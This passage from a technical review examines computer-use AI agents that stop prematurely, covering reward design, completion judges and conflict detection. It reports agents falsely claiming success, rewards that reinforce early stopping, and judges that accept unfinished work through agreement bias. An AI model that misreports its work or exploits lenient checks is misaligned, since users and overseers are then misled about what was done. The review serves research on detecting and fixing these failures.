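| 1 | The agent submitted a valid email address with weekly specials selected | 0.35 |
| 2 | The site has stored a subscription that matches what the agent submitted | 0.30 |
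| 3 | The site's confirmation refers to that subscription | 0.35 |

Under this dense reward, an agent that passes only the first checkpoint scores 0.35, one that passes the first two scores 0.65, and one that completes the task scores 1. A binary reward would give the first two agents 0. Neither reward depends on whether the agent calls "done", so an agent that subscribes and then keeps browsing the site until it runs out of steps also scores 1.

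The third checkpoint in the printed code has a mistake. It compares the subscription number in the confirmation with the number in the agent's attempt. If the agent does nothing, neither number exists, and the evaluator's JavaScript treats two missing values as equal. The checkpoint therefore passes, and the agent scores 0.35, the same as an agent that passes only the first checkpoint.

*ProCredit* (2026), a method for training agents on their progress, avoids this mistake by using only checks that fail at the start of the task, so progress always begins at zero. In InfiniteWeb, the mistake could easily go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues had people inspect 100 tasks, and 95 passed, but the inspectors checked whether each evaluator correctly recognized a completed task. The newsletter evaluator does, because only a completed subscription scores 1, but its partial scores are wrong. It is unknown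 how many other evaluators share the mistake, and the examples below assume that doing nothing scores 0.

### How eight attempts become a lesson

Zhang and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The agent attempts the same task eight times, and the method compares each attempt with the others. Run i, with reward r_i, receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_8)) / std(r_1, ..., r_8)

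where std is the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training then makes the actions in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely. In the standard form of GRPO, every action in a run receives the same advantage, including the final "done".

If all eight runs score 0, the mean is also 0, so every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the task. (To avoid dividing by zero, programs in practice add a tiny number to the standard deviation or skip the group.)

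Suppose three runs pass the first newsletter checkpoint and stop, and the other five score 0. The mean is 0.131 and the standard deviation is 0.169, so each of the three gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the five gets about −0.77. Training reinforces the steps that led to the form, which is useful, but it also reinforces the decision to stop there.

If seven runs stop early with a reward of 0.35 and one completes the task with a reward of 1, stopping early has the opposite effect. The mean reward is 0.431 and the standard deviation is 0.215, so the seven runs get an advantage of about −0.38 each, and the run that finished gets +2.65.

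| Rewards in the group | Runs at 0 | Runs that stop at 0.35 | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Five at 0, three at 0.35 | −0.77 | +1.29 | – |
| Seven at 0.35, one at 1 | – | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Four at 0, three at 0.35, one at 1 | −0.79 | +0.29 | +2.29 |
| Eight at 0.35 | – | 0 | – |

In the table's fourth group, one run finishes, but the three early stops still get a positive advantage because their reward of 0.35 is above the group's mean of 0.256. Under a binary reward, they would have scored 0 and received an advantage of −0.38.

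Reducing the partial credit would fix the fourth group but not the second. In the second, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward, so the early stops would get an advantage of +1.29 even if the first checkpoint were worth only 0.01. In the fourth, the early stops get a negative advantage once the checkpoint is worth less than 0.2. A small partial reward therefore gives as strong a training signal as a larger one when no run finishes, and encourages early stops less when at least one does.

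Training can get stuck in the last group. If the agent has learned to stop at the same point every time, all the rewards are equal, so training doesn't teach it to continue. This can change only if at least one of the eight runs happens to continue. The chance of that is about 34% if the agent continues past a given screen 5% of the time, and about 8% if it does so 1% of the time. Sampling the agent's actions with more randomness helps, and Zhang and colleagues used a fair amount during training. In Lee and Choi's email run, three of four extra samples clicked Send on the screen where the agent had stopped, which shows that some models vary enough for this to work.

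The reward does not penalize extra steps, so an agent that has earned a reward of 0.35 can only gain by continuing, unless it undoes its own work. In the long run, this favours agents that finish the task. Reinforcing partial runs may even be a necessary stage, because an agent that reaches the form more often has more chances to get past it.

### How often nobody finishes

To compare dense and binary rewards, Zhang and colleagues ran the untrained model four times on each of 4,000 generated tasks. They counted a task as usable for training if the four runs did not all get the same reward. 767 tasks were usable with the dense reward and 174 with the binary reward.

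A binary reward distinguishes between runs whenever some finish and others don't. On the other 593 tasks, 77% of the usable ones, all four runs must therefore have failed, with some getting further than others, as in the second kind of group. On each of these tasks, the highest advantage would go to an unfinished run.

Many of those runs may have hit the 15-step limit instead of stopping early. The untrained model completed only 7.4% of InfiniteWeb tasks, and its successful runs averaged 10.3 steps, which left little room for mistakes. If most of the partial runs ended at the limit, training would have reinforced their progress without reinforcing a declaration that the task was done. The counts don't show whether hitting the limit or stopping early was more common. They also describe the model before training, and groups with at least one finished run should become more frequent as it improves.

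Even with a dense reward, about 81% of the tasks taught the model nothing, since all four runs got the same score.

### What the training achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 600 tasks, with eight runs per task and at most 15 steps per run. They compared it with the original model on desktop tasks (OSWorld-Verified), live websites (Online-Mind2Web) and phone tasks (MobileWorld). They also trained a copy in the same way on websites written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

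| Test | Before training | Trained on Claude Code's sites | Trained on InfiniteWeb's sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 24.5% | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 23.0% | 23.7% | 28.7% |
| MobileWorld | 6.4% | 5.1% | 10.3% |

The OSWorld score rose with more training, to 27.3% after 200 tasks, 29.7% after 400 and 31.4% after 600. Repeated runs varied by only about one point, so the improvement is real.

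Training on Claude Code's sites barely helped, which shows that practice on any generated website is not enough. Those sites had 4.9 pages on average, compared with 12.6 for InfiniteWeb, and their code was less complete. Incomplete code could particularly affect when agents stop, because if a site's checkout doesn't work, an agent that continues to the last step gets no more reward than one that stops at the cart. But the sites differed in several ways, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

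On OSWorld, scores rose by 14 points on Chrome tasks, 13 on Thunderbird tasks and 11 on operating system tasks, but barely changed for presentations (29.7% to 29.8%) or spreadsheets (11.7% to 12.8%). If the model had learned a general habit of finishing, it should have improved in every program, unless something else, such as not knowing how to do the work, held it back on presentations and spreadsheets.

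If the model had mainly learned to keep going, long tasks should also have benefited most. On Online-Mind2Web, success on hard tasks was still at its initial 5.3% after 400 training tasks, then rose to 9.2%, a large relative gain. Success on medium tasks reached 27.3% after 400 training tasks, then fell back to 23.1%. These figures are too erratic to support a conclusion about task length.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the model stopped prematurely before and after training. Their evidence that it learned to finish is the Spotify case and the other hand-picked examples. The higher scores could have come mostly from better clicking or navigation. The OSWorld gain is about 25 tasks. Kumar and colleagues counted 118 false completions by the same model before this training, though with a limit of 100 steps. If the two set-ups are comparable, training turned at most about a fifth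 of those false completions into successes.

The paper also doesn't compare the final scores of models trained with dense and binary rewards. A dense reward makes more tasks usable for training, but this doesn't show that the agent learns the right thing from them. Training a second copy of the model on the same 600 tasks with a binary reward, and labelling how each test run ended, would settle this.

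### Crediting the right steps

Much of the difficulty in training agents to finish comes from giving a whole run a single score. When an agent reaches a form and stops too early, the steps that got it there deserve credit, but the decision to stop doesn't. *ProCredit* measures progress after every turn, so these steps can be scored separately. In one of its examples, an agent changes the time of one alarm and turns off another called Gym, passing one check each time, but leaves a third called Work switched on. A method that credited only the turns in which progress rose would reward the two changes but not a "done" that followed them.

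Another approach is to cap the reward for an unfinished run. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents that call software tools, gives a reward of up to 1 for a completed task and up to 0.3 for an uncompleted one, depending on the share of required actions the agent took. Without this partial credit, on 38% of the training tasks every run would get the same reward. As the worked groups show, the cap matters mainly when at least one run finishes.

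*Bench2Robust* also deducts 0.02 for each step beyond the twelfth, down to a minimum of 0.3, so a completed run of 47 steps or more earns no more than the best unfinished run. The deduction is meant to prevent waste, but on long tasks it removes much of the reason to finish.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) gives partial credit for milestones in failed runs and treats successful runs differently. It updates the milestones as the agent's strategies change. In a comparison of reward methods for computer-use agents, *StainFlow* (2026) points out that milestones can still miss progress made by another route.

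*How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026) measures how much harm a narrow reward, which accepts only one expected solution, can do. The baseline model succeeded on 38.7% of 465 test cases. Training with the narrow reward raised this to 41.1%, while training with a reward for any valid solution raised it to 51.6%. In one group, seven runs correctly deleted an alarm in three actions. One used the expected method, a long press, and the other six used the edit screen. The narrow reward gave those six a negative advantage.

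The same thing could happen with InfiniteWeb's markers. Suppose a shopping task has equally weighted markers for searching, viewing, adding to the cart and checking out. An agent that finds the product by browsing a category and then buys it scores 0.75, because it never searched. An agent that searches, views the product, adds it to the cart and stops also scores 0.75, so training would not favour the purchase over the abandoned cart.

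*Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) is one of the few works on training computer-use agents that explicitly target premature termination. One of its examples is a four-step run that ends when the agent reaches the Theme option. The method ranks failed runs by finding where each one departs from a successful run and estimating how many steps it wasted afterwards. This separates an early stop from aimless wandering, but when two runs go wrong at the same point, the ranking may favour the one that stops at once, because it wastes fewer steps than the one that keeps trying.

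### Learning from complete demonstrations

An agent can also learn when to stop by imitating people who finish their tasks. For *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded 22,625 tasks that people carried out on their own computers, averaging 18.6 steps. They asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. After the last recorded action in each demonstration, they added a screenshot of the finished state and a termination action. The agent therefore trains on one correct ending per task and many earlier screens where the person continued.

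Wang and colleagues took the unusual step of measuring stopping directly. In a separate test of 100 recorded tasks, a model predicts the next action at each step, and a termination action counts as correct only at the right step.

| Model | Correct clicks and other mouse actions | Correct termination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| OpenCUA-7B, trained from it | 79.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 66.6% | 41.5% |
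| OpenCUA-32B, trained from it | 81.9% | 55.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 71.7% | 80.0% |

Training improved termination a great deal in the small model and moderately in the larger one. OpenAI's agent, which was not trained on these demonstrations, was worse than OpenCUA-32B at mouse actions but much better at stopping at the right time. Agents that are better at using the mouse are therefore not always better at judging when a task is complete.

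The termination figure covers both stopping too early and stopping too late, so it doesn't show which error the training reduced. The test also replays a person's run, in which every earlier step is roughly right, whereas in a real run the agent has to judge the results of its own mistakes. In Lee and Choi's experiment with real runs, OpenCUA-7B still falsely claimed success on about 241 of 361 tasks. Wang and colleagues inspected failures on OSWorld and found both kinds of termination error. They also found that some otherwise correct runs failed because the agent forgot to click Save.

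Demonstrations can also come from software tutorials on the web. A model compares consecutive frames of the video and infers the click or keystroke between them. This is much cheaper than hiring people to record tasks, but the model can't infer the decision to stop, because stopping doesn't change the screen. The researcher has to add the termination action at the end of the recording, which is correct only if the tutorial ends when the task does. A presenter who says "and then just save it" without doing so would teach the agent to stop without saving.

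*CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger resource of this kind, with continuous video of experts completing about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop programs. Video captures moments that separate screenshots can miss, such as a person watching a progress bar before closing a window. An agent might learn from these moments to wait for a result. Nayak and colleagues did not compare training on video with training on screenshots, which they leave to future work.

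### All-or-nothing rewards on the desktop

In *COMPUTERRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on desktop tasks. The agents could call program functions as well as operate the screen. They first learned to imitate successful runs by several stronger models, then went through reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO that compares individual steps instead of whole runs. A step earns 1 if it has the right format, contributes to the solution and belongs to a run that completed the task. Every other step earns 0, so agents get no partial credit for unfinished tasks.

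An early stop can never get a positive advantage under this rule. Suppose seven runs stop after four steps and one finishes in 13. The group then contains 28 steps with a reward of 0 and 13 with a reward of 1. Each step of the early stops gets an advantage of −0.68, compared with −0.38 when GRPO compares whole runs. However, the rule also penalizes the useful steps before the stop, and the agent learns nothing from a task it never completes.

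Lai and colleagues also found that their agent's choices grew less varied after a few hundred training steps, and its success rate stopped improving. They collected successful runs from earlier in training, trained the model to imitate a random selection of them, and then resumed trial and error. The imitation restored some variety without changing the success rate much. This could help an agent that always stops at the same screen, if the collection includes at least one run that got past it.

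Training Qwen2.5-14B by imitation raised its OSWorld success rate from 15.2% to 31.9%. A first round of trial and error raised it to 42.0%, and a second to 45.8%. Lai and colleagues did not measure how training affected stopping. They sorted the remaining errors into vision, work across several applications, "illusion" and others, with no category for early stops.

Two of the failures that Lai and colleagues describe may nevertheless be early stops. In one, the agent had to append text to each of three lines and save the result in a file, but it printed the original lines in the terminal and exited. They classify this as misunderstanding the question. In the other, the agent had to change GIMP's theme from dark to light. It failed several times to open the preferences window and exited with the theme unchanged. They attribute this failure to inaccurate clicking, but the agent also gave up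 on a feasible task.

### Training the decision itself

The clearest test of how rewards affect stopping comes from image editing. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that creates an image, checks it, and either edits it again or declares it done. In the main version of the training, the model loses 0.5 points for declaring a wrong image done and gets no bonus for declaring a correct one done. If the model assigns probability p to the image being correct, declaring it done has an expected penalty of 0.5 × (1 − p). This creates an incentive to keep repairing the image unless p = 1.

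A second version added a bonus for correctly declaring an image done and a penalty for editing one that was already correct. These changes gave stopping the higher expected reward whenever the model was more than 50% confident that the image was correct. Final accuracy fell from 82% to 79%, and 112 of the 116 remaining failures were wrong images that the model had declared done. Because the 112 is only a share of failures, the fall in accuracy is better evidence that the changes hurt performance, though it comes from one training run of each version.

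Computer-use agents could be trained with a similar penalty, but it is awkward to combine with partial credit. In the group where three runs stop at 0.35 and five score 0, if only the three falsely claimed success, a penalty of 0.5 would lower their reward to −0.15. Their advantage would change from +1.29 to −1.29, and the five runs that achieved nothing would get +0.77. If all eight had falsely claimed success, the penalty would change no advantages, because it would lower every reward equally. The penalty works best when some runs reach the same checkpoint and keep going.

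Another method trains the agent with a teacher that has more information. In *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026), a model solves written problems while a second copy, given the reference solution, follows the same text. Training brings the first copy's choice to continue or stop closer to the second's. It also discourages repetition so that the model doesn't learn to ramble. For a computer-use agent, the teacher could have a list of everything the task requires. On the Spotify search page, the list would let the teacher detect that the program was not yet installed. The work on written problems can't show whether the agent could learn to recognize this without the list.

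Other work instead trains systems to end runs early to save money. *StopLoss* (2026) adds a monitor that stops runs likely to fail. It trains the monitor on short stretches of past runs and labels every stretch of a failed run as a reason to abort, even those in which the agent was doing well. The monitor could therefore stop an agent that would have recovered.

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) is about coding agents that keep working after they have finished the task. Its training examples come from each point in the agent's own runs where a test had passed. If nothing the agent did afterwards repaired the code, the point becomes an example of when to stop; otherwise, the agent's actual next step becomes an example of when to continue. This produced a stop example in 273 of 460 runs.

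An agent that stops too early needs the second kind of example. To collect such examples for computer use, a researcher would have to let runs continue past the agent's first "done" and check whether the extra steps completed the task. Lee and Choi's software already does the first part by rejecting a stop and making the agent choose another action.

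## Checking completion before the agent is allowed to stop

A run-time check requires a second model to approve an agent's decision to stop, whereas training tries to improve the agent's own judgement of when a task is complete. When the agent signals "done", the second model, called a completion judge, compares the task with the screen and accepts or rejects the claim. If the judge rejects it, the run continues, usually with a note on what is missing.

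A judge should easily catch the false claim of completion in the Spotify run, because a page of search results shows no sign of an installed program. But catching it doesn't finish the task, and a judge can also reject work that is complete.

### How VLAA-GUI decides whether to stop

Han and colleagues call the check in their agent VLAA-GUI the Completeness-Aware Planner. It works as follows:

1. Before its first action, the agent rewrites the instruction as one to three success criteria that it can check on the screen, such as a file name in a folder or the position of a switch. If a requirement isn't visible, the agent looks for a visible sign of it. It marks any criterion that needs an exact value, such as a font size.
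2. At every step, the agent compares each criterion with the screenshot and the recent history. It also checks the effect of its last action. A click on a menu should open something, and a save should produce a new file or a confirmation message.
3. The agent may signal "done" only when every criterion is satisfied and the screen has stopped changing.
4. A separate completion judge then reads the original instruction again, together with the current screenshot and the recent steps. It accepts the claim only if it finds direct visual evidence for every requirement, including visible confirmation that a file was saved or a message was sent. Otherwise its reasons go into the agent's history and the run continues.

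The criteria describe the finished state rather than the steps to reach it, so an agent that has carried out its whole plan can still check the screen against them. But an agent that misunderstands the task can write criteria that are too weak. The agent that stopped at the empty Menards rebate form might have written "the rebate page is open" and passed its own check. The judge therefore starts from the user's instruction and doesn't rely on the agent's criteria.

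The judge has instructions to "prefer false negatives over false positives", meaning it should risk rejecting finished work rather than accepting unfinished work. The software also overrides an acceptance if the judge lists missing steps or writes something like "not sure". But the judge is the same model as the agent, run with less randomness, so the two may make the same mistakes.

### Two rejected claims about a slide number

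In one OSWorld task, the user could barely see the slide number in a LibreOffice presentation and wanted it red. The agent opened the master slide, a template that controls how other slides look, changed the colour there and signalled "done". The judge rejected the claim because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved. According to the *VLAA-GUI* project page, the colour had not changed in the normal view.

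The agent then queried a search tool, which returned a short tutorial with a warning that a presentation can have several master slides. The agent found a second one, named OBJECT, applied the colour to both and signalled "done" again. The judge rejected this claim too, because the file was still unsaved. The agent pressed Ctrl+S, and the judge accepted the task as complete.

When the agent first claimed to be done, it had edited a template that didn't control the number, and it needed information it didn't have. At the second claim, it had missed only the commit action, a single keystroke to save the file. The first rejection had already mentioned the unsaved file, but the agent saved it only because the check was repeated.

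### Gains, losses and the step budget

Han and colleagues ran VLAA-GUI with and without the check on OSWorld-Verified. The number of true claims is again estimated from the share of claims that were correct.

| Model and step limit | False claims, without → with the check | True claims (estimate) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | 105 → 91 | 240 → 252 | 68.81% → 71.67% |
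| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | 98 → 86 | 239 → 250 | 68.53% → 71.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15 steps | 73 → 63 | 216 → 226 | about 61.6% → 64.13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | 102 → 100 | 236 → 237 | 67.34% → 68.77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | 97 → 72 | 233 → 211 | 66.00% → 63.14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 steps | 63 → 28 | 194 → 150 | about 54.5% → 43.15% |

With Sonnet, the total number of claims hardly changed. False claims fell by 10 to 14 and true claims rose by 10 to 12, so most of the tasks that no longer ended in a false claim seem to have succeeded instead. At 100 steps, the gain was about ten tasks. Some of that could be chance, but the gain was similar at all three step limits.

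With Gemini and a limit of 50 steps, the check removed about 25 false completion claims but also about 22 true ones. At 15 steps, it removed 35 false claims and about 44 true ones. The agent completed far fewer tasks with the check in the 15-step setting, even though the share of its claims that were true rose the most there, from 75.5% to 84.3%.

Han and colleagues attribute the losses to the extra actions that checking requires, which leave Gemini with too few steps for the task when the step limit is low. In a smaller study of 60 tasks with Gemini and a limit of 100 steps, adding the check to a basic version of the agent raised the average number of actions per task from 16.8 to 27.3 and model calls from 28.4 to 89.1. The score rose only from 65.05% to 67.19%. When the agent also had the search tool and a component that interrupts loops, it made 47.4 calls per task and scored 77.15%. A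 rejection probably leads to fewer extra model calls when the agent can find out what to do next, as it could in the slide-number task.

The check helped more on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 tasks on Windows. Removing it there lowered Gemini's success rate at 50 steps from 60.4% to 51.3%, or by about 14 tasks. About nine of those were office tasks, where success fell from 32.6% to 11.6%. The check may have been catching unsaved documents, but Han and colleagues don't break these failures down. On media tasks and small utilities such as the clock, the agent did slightly better without the check.

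Han and colleagues also added the check to CoAct-1, an agent from another group, and its score on 60 OSWorld tasks rose from 65.13% to 68.91%. This gain was larger than the gain from adding either the search tool or the loop component alone, but it amounts to only two or three tasks.

Even with the check, Sonnet made 91 false claims at 100 steps. Each had passed both the agent's own criteria and the separate judge.

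### Why judges accept unfinished work

In *Are We Done Yet?*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2025) tested how well a model can judge completion from the task description and the final screenshot alone. They wrote 1,260 tasks for 42 built-in macOS programs, ranging from opening the calendar to filtering the App Store for free apps and opening the first result. Three agents attempted the tasks, people labelled the outcomes, and five models judged them. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 73% and was highest when Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged UI-TARS.

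Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well such a judge would work as a check. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks, a judge that accepts every claim of completion is 60% accurate but catches no failures. Sumyk and Kosovan also let each agent try once more after a rejection, using the judge's explanation. Success rates rose by a relative 27% on average, which would take an agent from 40% to about 51%. They didn't compare this with a second attempt without the explanation, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

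In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) measured separately how often judges reject successful runs and how often they accept failed ones. They had 14 models judge about 1,300 runs on web and desktop tasks. The judges accepted most of the successful runs but also many of the failed ones, a tendency the paper calls agreement bias. In one web task, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched, put an item in the cart without comparing prices, and stopped before the checkout. The judge still accepted the run and wrote a justification.

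The bias persisted when Andrade and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, took a majority vote over several answers or reworded the scoring instructions. Voting can't correct a case that the judge usually gets wrong, because most of the votes will be wrong. In repeated samples on failed web runs, one judge was right only 48% of the time. The bias was worse when the judge could answer only "success" or "failure" than when it could also answer "partial success".

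Their remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgement into two steps. The model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually complete such a task. It then judges the run with that description in its input. The model writes the description before seeing what the agent did, so it can't tailor the description to the agent's work. Asking for both steps in one response worked less well because the models tended to base the description on the run.

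These are the results for four of the judges on OSWorld runs by UI-TARS-1.5, the model that stopped at the Spotify search results.

| Judge | Successful runs accepted, before → after | Failed runs rejected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% → 99% | 49% → 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% → 92% | 63% → 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93% → 88% | 76% → 84% |
| GPT-5 | 90% → 90% | 86% → 92% |

The two-step method caught more failures with every judge, but two of the four also rejected more successful runs. Some of those rejections were reasonable, because an agent can pass the test by luck. For example, it may buy the first search result without checking prices and happen to pick the cheapest item. Stronger judges showed less bias, so current models may do better than these four. However, Andrade and colleagues also found more severe bias when stronger agents produced the runs, so a better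 judge may face harder cases.

### What a rejection does to a live run

Andrade and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to supervise agents while they worked. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images, the judge stepped in whenever the agent tried to stop. An ordinary judge raised the success rate only from 45% to 46%. The two-step judge raised it to 54%, but used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone.

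The two-step judge wrongly rejected correct work on 7.4% of the tasks. In most of those cases the agent did extra checking and still succeeded. Only 0.8% of all tasks turned from success to failure, while about 10% turned from failure to success. In one of the harmful rejections, the user would accept an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required the cheapest across both states, and the agent ran out of steps trying to comply.

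On OSWorld, UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded on 22% of the tasks without the two-step judge, 25% when the judge checked only its attempts to stop, and 27% when the judge checked progress every five steps. UI-TARS tended to get off track early and couldn't recover, so a check at the end often came too late.

Frequent checking has a cost that *Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) analyses. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to a good step with probability ε, independently each time. Over T steps, the probability of at least one wrong objection is

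1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.02 and 50 steps, this probability is 64%. If the judge checks only three commit actions at the same error rate, it is at most 6%. Andrade and colleagues' judge gave the agent written feedback, and a capable agent can recover from mistaken feedback. A judge that blocks the action outright would do more damage at the same error rate.

### Evidence that the screenshot lacks

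Some errors come from hidden state, which a judge can't detect by reasoning more carefully. *VeriCUA* describes a judge that can read files, databases and settings as well as the screen. It counts a requirement as satisfied only when it finds evidence independent of the agent's report of success. On OSWorld, it accepted 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9% for a judge that decided in a single pass from the observations it was given. Across three test environments, it rejected about 80% of false reports of completion.

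But the *VeriCUA* judge recognized only 71.3% of the successful runs, partly because it gave no verdict in 22% of cases and the evaluation counted those as failures. That is acceptable when choosing runs to train on, because discarding a good one does little harm. If the judge were used to check live runs, it would send many agents back to work they had already finished. The judge started only after the run had ended, so the results don't show how agents would respond to its rejections.

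*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites a judge that inspects the computer without changing anything, which raised accuracy on OSWorld-Verified from 84.7% to 92.9%. The paper's own method uses one completion judge both in training and to decide whether the agent may stop.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) also uses screenshots but requires more evidence from them. Its judge looks for evidence that the agent made the requested change, so an agent can't pass just because the setting was already right. It also checks that fields the user wanted to keep still show the same values. The judge doesn't see the agent's reasoning, which should make it harder for the agent to persuade it that the task is complete. Hiding the reasoning is unlikely to be enough by itself, since Andrade and colleagues found agreement bias even when judges saw none of the agent's own text.

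### When the agent signals "done" again

Rejecting a premature "done" signal helps only if the agent then does something different. Lee and Choi built a completion check based on VLAA-GUI's for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, using the same model as the judge. After a rejection, the model signalled "done" again in 73.4% of cases, and the task failed in 75.9%.

The 75.9% failure rate comes from one small model judging itself, and it is less bad than it sounds. A good judge rejects runs that would otherwise fail, so if all the rejected claims had been false, the check would have turned about a quarter of those runs into successes. The overall success rate is better evidence of the check's effect. It was 35.31% without the check and 34.22% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The judge was also lenient despite its strict instructions. It accepted the agent's claim in 95 of the 112 failed tasks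 where it ruled on one.

Lee and Choi conclude that small models have trouble turning written criticism into a different action. When the model proposes to stop, their method, CANDID, takes four more samples from it instead of giving it criticism, and accepts the stop only if all four agree. Otherwise it carries out one of the other sampled actions, such as the click on Send in the email run.

They compared this rule with a majority vote on OpenCUA-7B, with a limit of 100 steps.

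| | No check | Majority vote | All must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 26.06% | 27.24% | 30.60% |
| False claims of success | 241 | 232 | 172 |
| Runs that reached the step limit | 19 | 29 | 65 |
| Proposed stops rejected | – | 5.5% | 49.9% |

Requiring agreement removed about 70 false claims but added only about 16 successes. Many of the other runs probably continued to the step limit, since about 45 more runs reached it. They still failed, but without telling the user that the work was done.

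For Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Lee and Choi combined the rule with a component that breaks loops. With a limit of 50 steps, the success rate rose from 35.31% to 38.80%, and the run time increased by about 10%. False claims rose slightly, from 97 to 105, while fewer runs reached the limit, so breaking loops probably accounted for much of the gain. The software redirected at least one stop in 85 tasks, and 67 of those (79%) still failed. That is close to the 75.9% for the check based on written criticism. CANDID still raised the success rate, which is another reason not to read the 75.9% as a measure of harm.

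The rule can't catch a model that is consistently wrong. Lee and Choi didn't use it on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B because its samples nearly always agreed. Sampling alternatives at every step instead of only at risky ones was much worse and lowered Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's success rate to 23.48%.

### When a check costs more than it gains

Suppose an agent makes T true claims of completion and F false ones. A check catches a share c of the false claims, and the agent goes on to complete a share g of those tasks. The check also rejects a share r of the true claims, and a share b of those tasks end in failure, for instance because the agent runs out of steps or undoes its own work. If the check acts only once per run, the change in the number of completed tasks is

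F·c·g − T·r·b

The first term is the number of tasks that the check rescues and the second is the number it spoils.

Published results suggest rough values, which are rounded here. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) studied agents that handle retail requests without a graphical interface. A final check rejected 83 of 137 incorrect runs (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), so c = 60% and r = 20%. In Lee and Choi's test, about 24% of tasks succeeded after a rejection, so g = 25%. In Andrade and colleagues' web test, about 11% of the wrongly rejected tasks ended in failure, so b = 10%. These values come from different agents and tasks, so the example shows only how the terms interact.

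If an agent claims to have completed 100 tasks and 70 of those claims are true, the check catches 18 of the 30 false claims, and the agent goes on to complete 4.5 of those tasks. The check also rejects 14 true claims, and 1.4 of those tasks then end in failure, so the net gain is 3.1 tasks. Wrongly rejected work is more likely to end in failure when the step budget is tight. If b, the share of wrongly rejected tasks that end in failure, rises from 10% to 50%, the check spoils 7 tasks and the net loss is 2.5 tasks.

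| True claims out of 100 | Tasks rescued | Net change if b = 10% | Net change if b = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −7.5 |
| 70 | 4.5 | +3.1 | −2.5 |
| 20 | 12 | +11.6 | +10 |

The same check therefore slightly hurts an agent whose completion claims are right 90% of the time, even with steps to spare, but helps a great deal when most claims are false. Strong agents are close to the first row on short tasks, but even they may be close to the last row on long workflows. The estimated gain for long workflows is probably too high, because missed work may be harder to repair there than g = 25% implies.

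The table also doesn't show how much more reliable a claim of completion is once the check has accepted it. In the middle row, the check initially accepts 56 true claims and 12 false ones, so 82% of accepted claims are true, compared with 70% without the check. In the retail study, rejecting claims cut the share of all runs that were wrong but reported as complete from 57.2% to 21.0%, without sending the agent back to finish the work. A person can finish the rejected runs, but will also have to review some that were already correct.

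## When stopping before the last step is right

An agent booking a flight may stop at the payment page to ask whether the price is acceptable. An evaluator that checks only the final state would record a failure because there is no booking, and a reward for finishing would train the agent to pay without asking. Stopping early is also right when the instruction is impossible or contradictory, or when following it would cause harm the user didn't intend.

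### Instructions that can't be followed

Huang and colleagues built a test called ConflictGUI from phone screenshots, each paired with an instruction for a single action. Language models rewrote some of the instructions to contain exactly one conflict, and people checked the results. Some conflicts are clear from the instruction alone, such as clicking a delete button to save a file. Others depend on the screen, such as selecting an item under $500 when the only item costs $842.03. In both cases, the agent should end the run and report failure.

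The ten models in the study chose the right action for about 74% of ordinary instructions but stopped on only about 7% of the conflicting ones. They usually took the kind of action the original instruction had called for. Some pointed out the conflict while reasoning but acted anyway, much as Kumar and colleagues' executor called "done" on tasks it had described as infeasible.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the model that stopped at the Spotify search results, stopped on only about 5% of the conflicting instructions. It can therefore quit a feasible task and also continue with an impossible one. Training it only to keep going might fix the first error but make the second worse.

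Huang and colleagues' remedy, ConflictGuard, doesn't retrain the model. It adds an instruction to check that the request makes sense and matches the screen, and it adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs. To prepare it, they compared that activity on 300 pairs of ordinary and conflicting instructions for each kind of conflict, and found the direction in which a conflict tends to shift it. They also found a direction, v, that separates responses that end the run from responses that click. At run time, the software measures how closely the current activity, h, points in either conflict direction. If the similarity passes a threshold, the software replaces h with

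h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push towards stopping. Below the threshold, h stays as it is. These are the averages for the five models they tried it on.

| | Right action on ordinary instructions | Stopped on conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.8% | 6.9% |
| With the instruction to check | 74.8% | 28.2% |
| With the instruction and the push | 73.1% | 58.6% |

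Success on ordinary instructions fell by 2.6 points. The drop doesn't show exactly how many more of them the models abandoned, because a wrong stop leaves the score unchanged if the model would otherwise have clicked in the wrong place. Even a small risk of wrongly stopping at each step could add up over a long task. If the whole drop came from wrong stops and the risk were the same at every step, an agent would have a 27% chance of stopping before the last step of a 13-step task.

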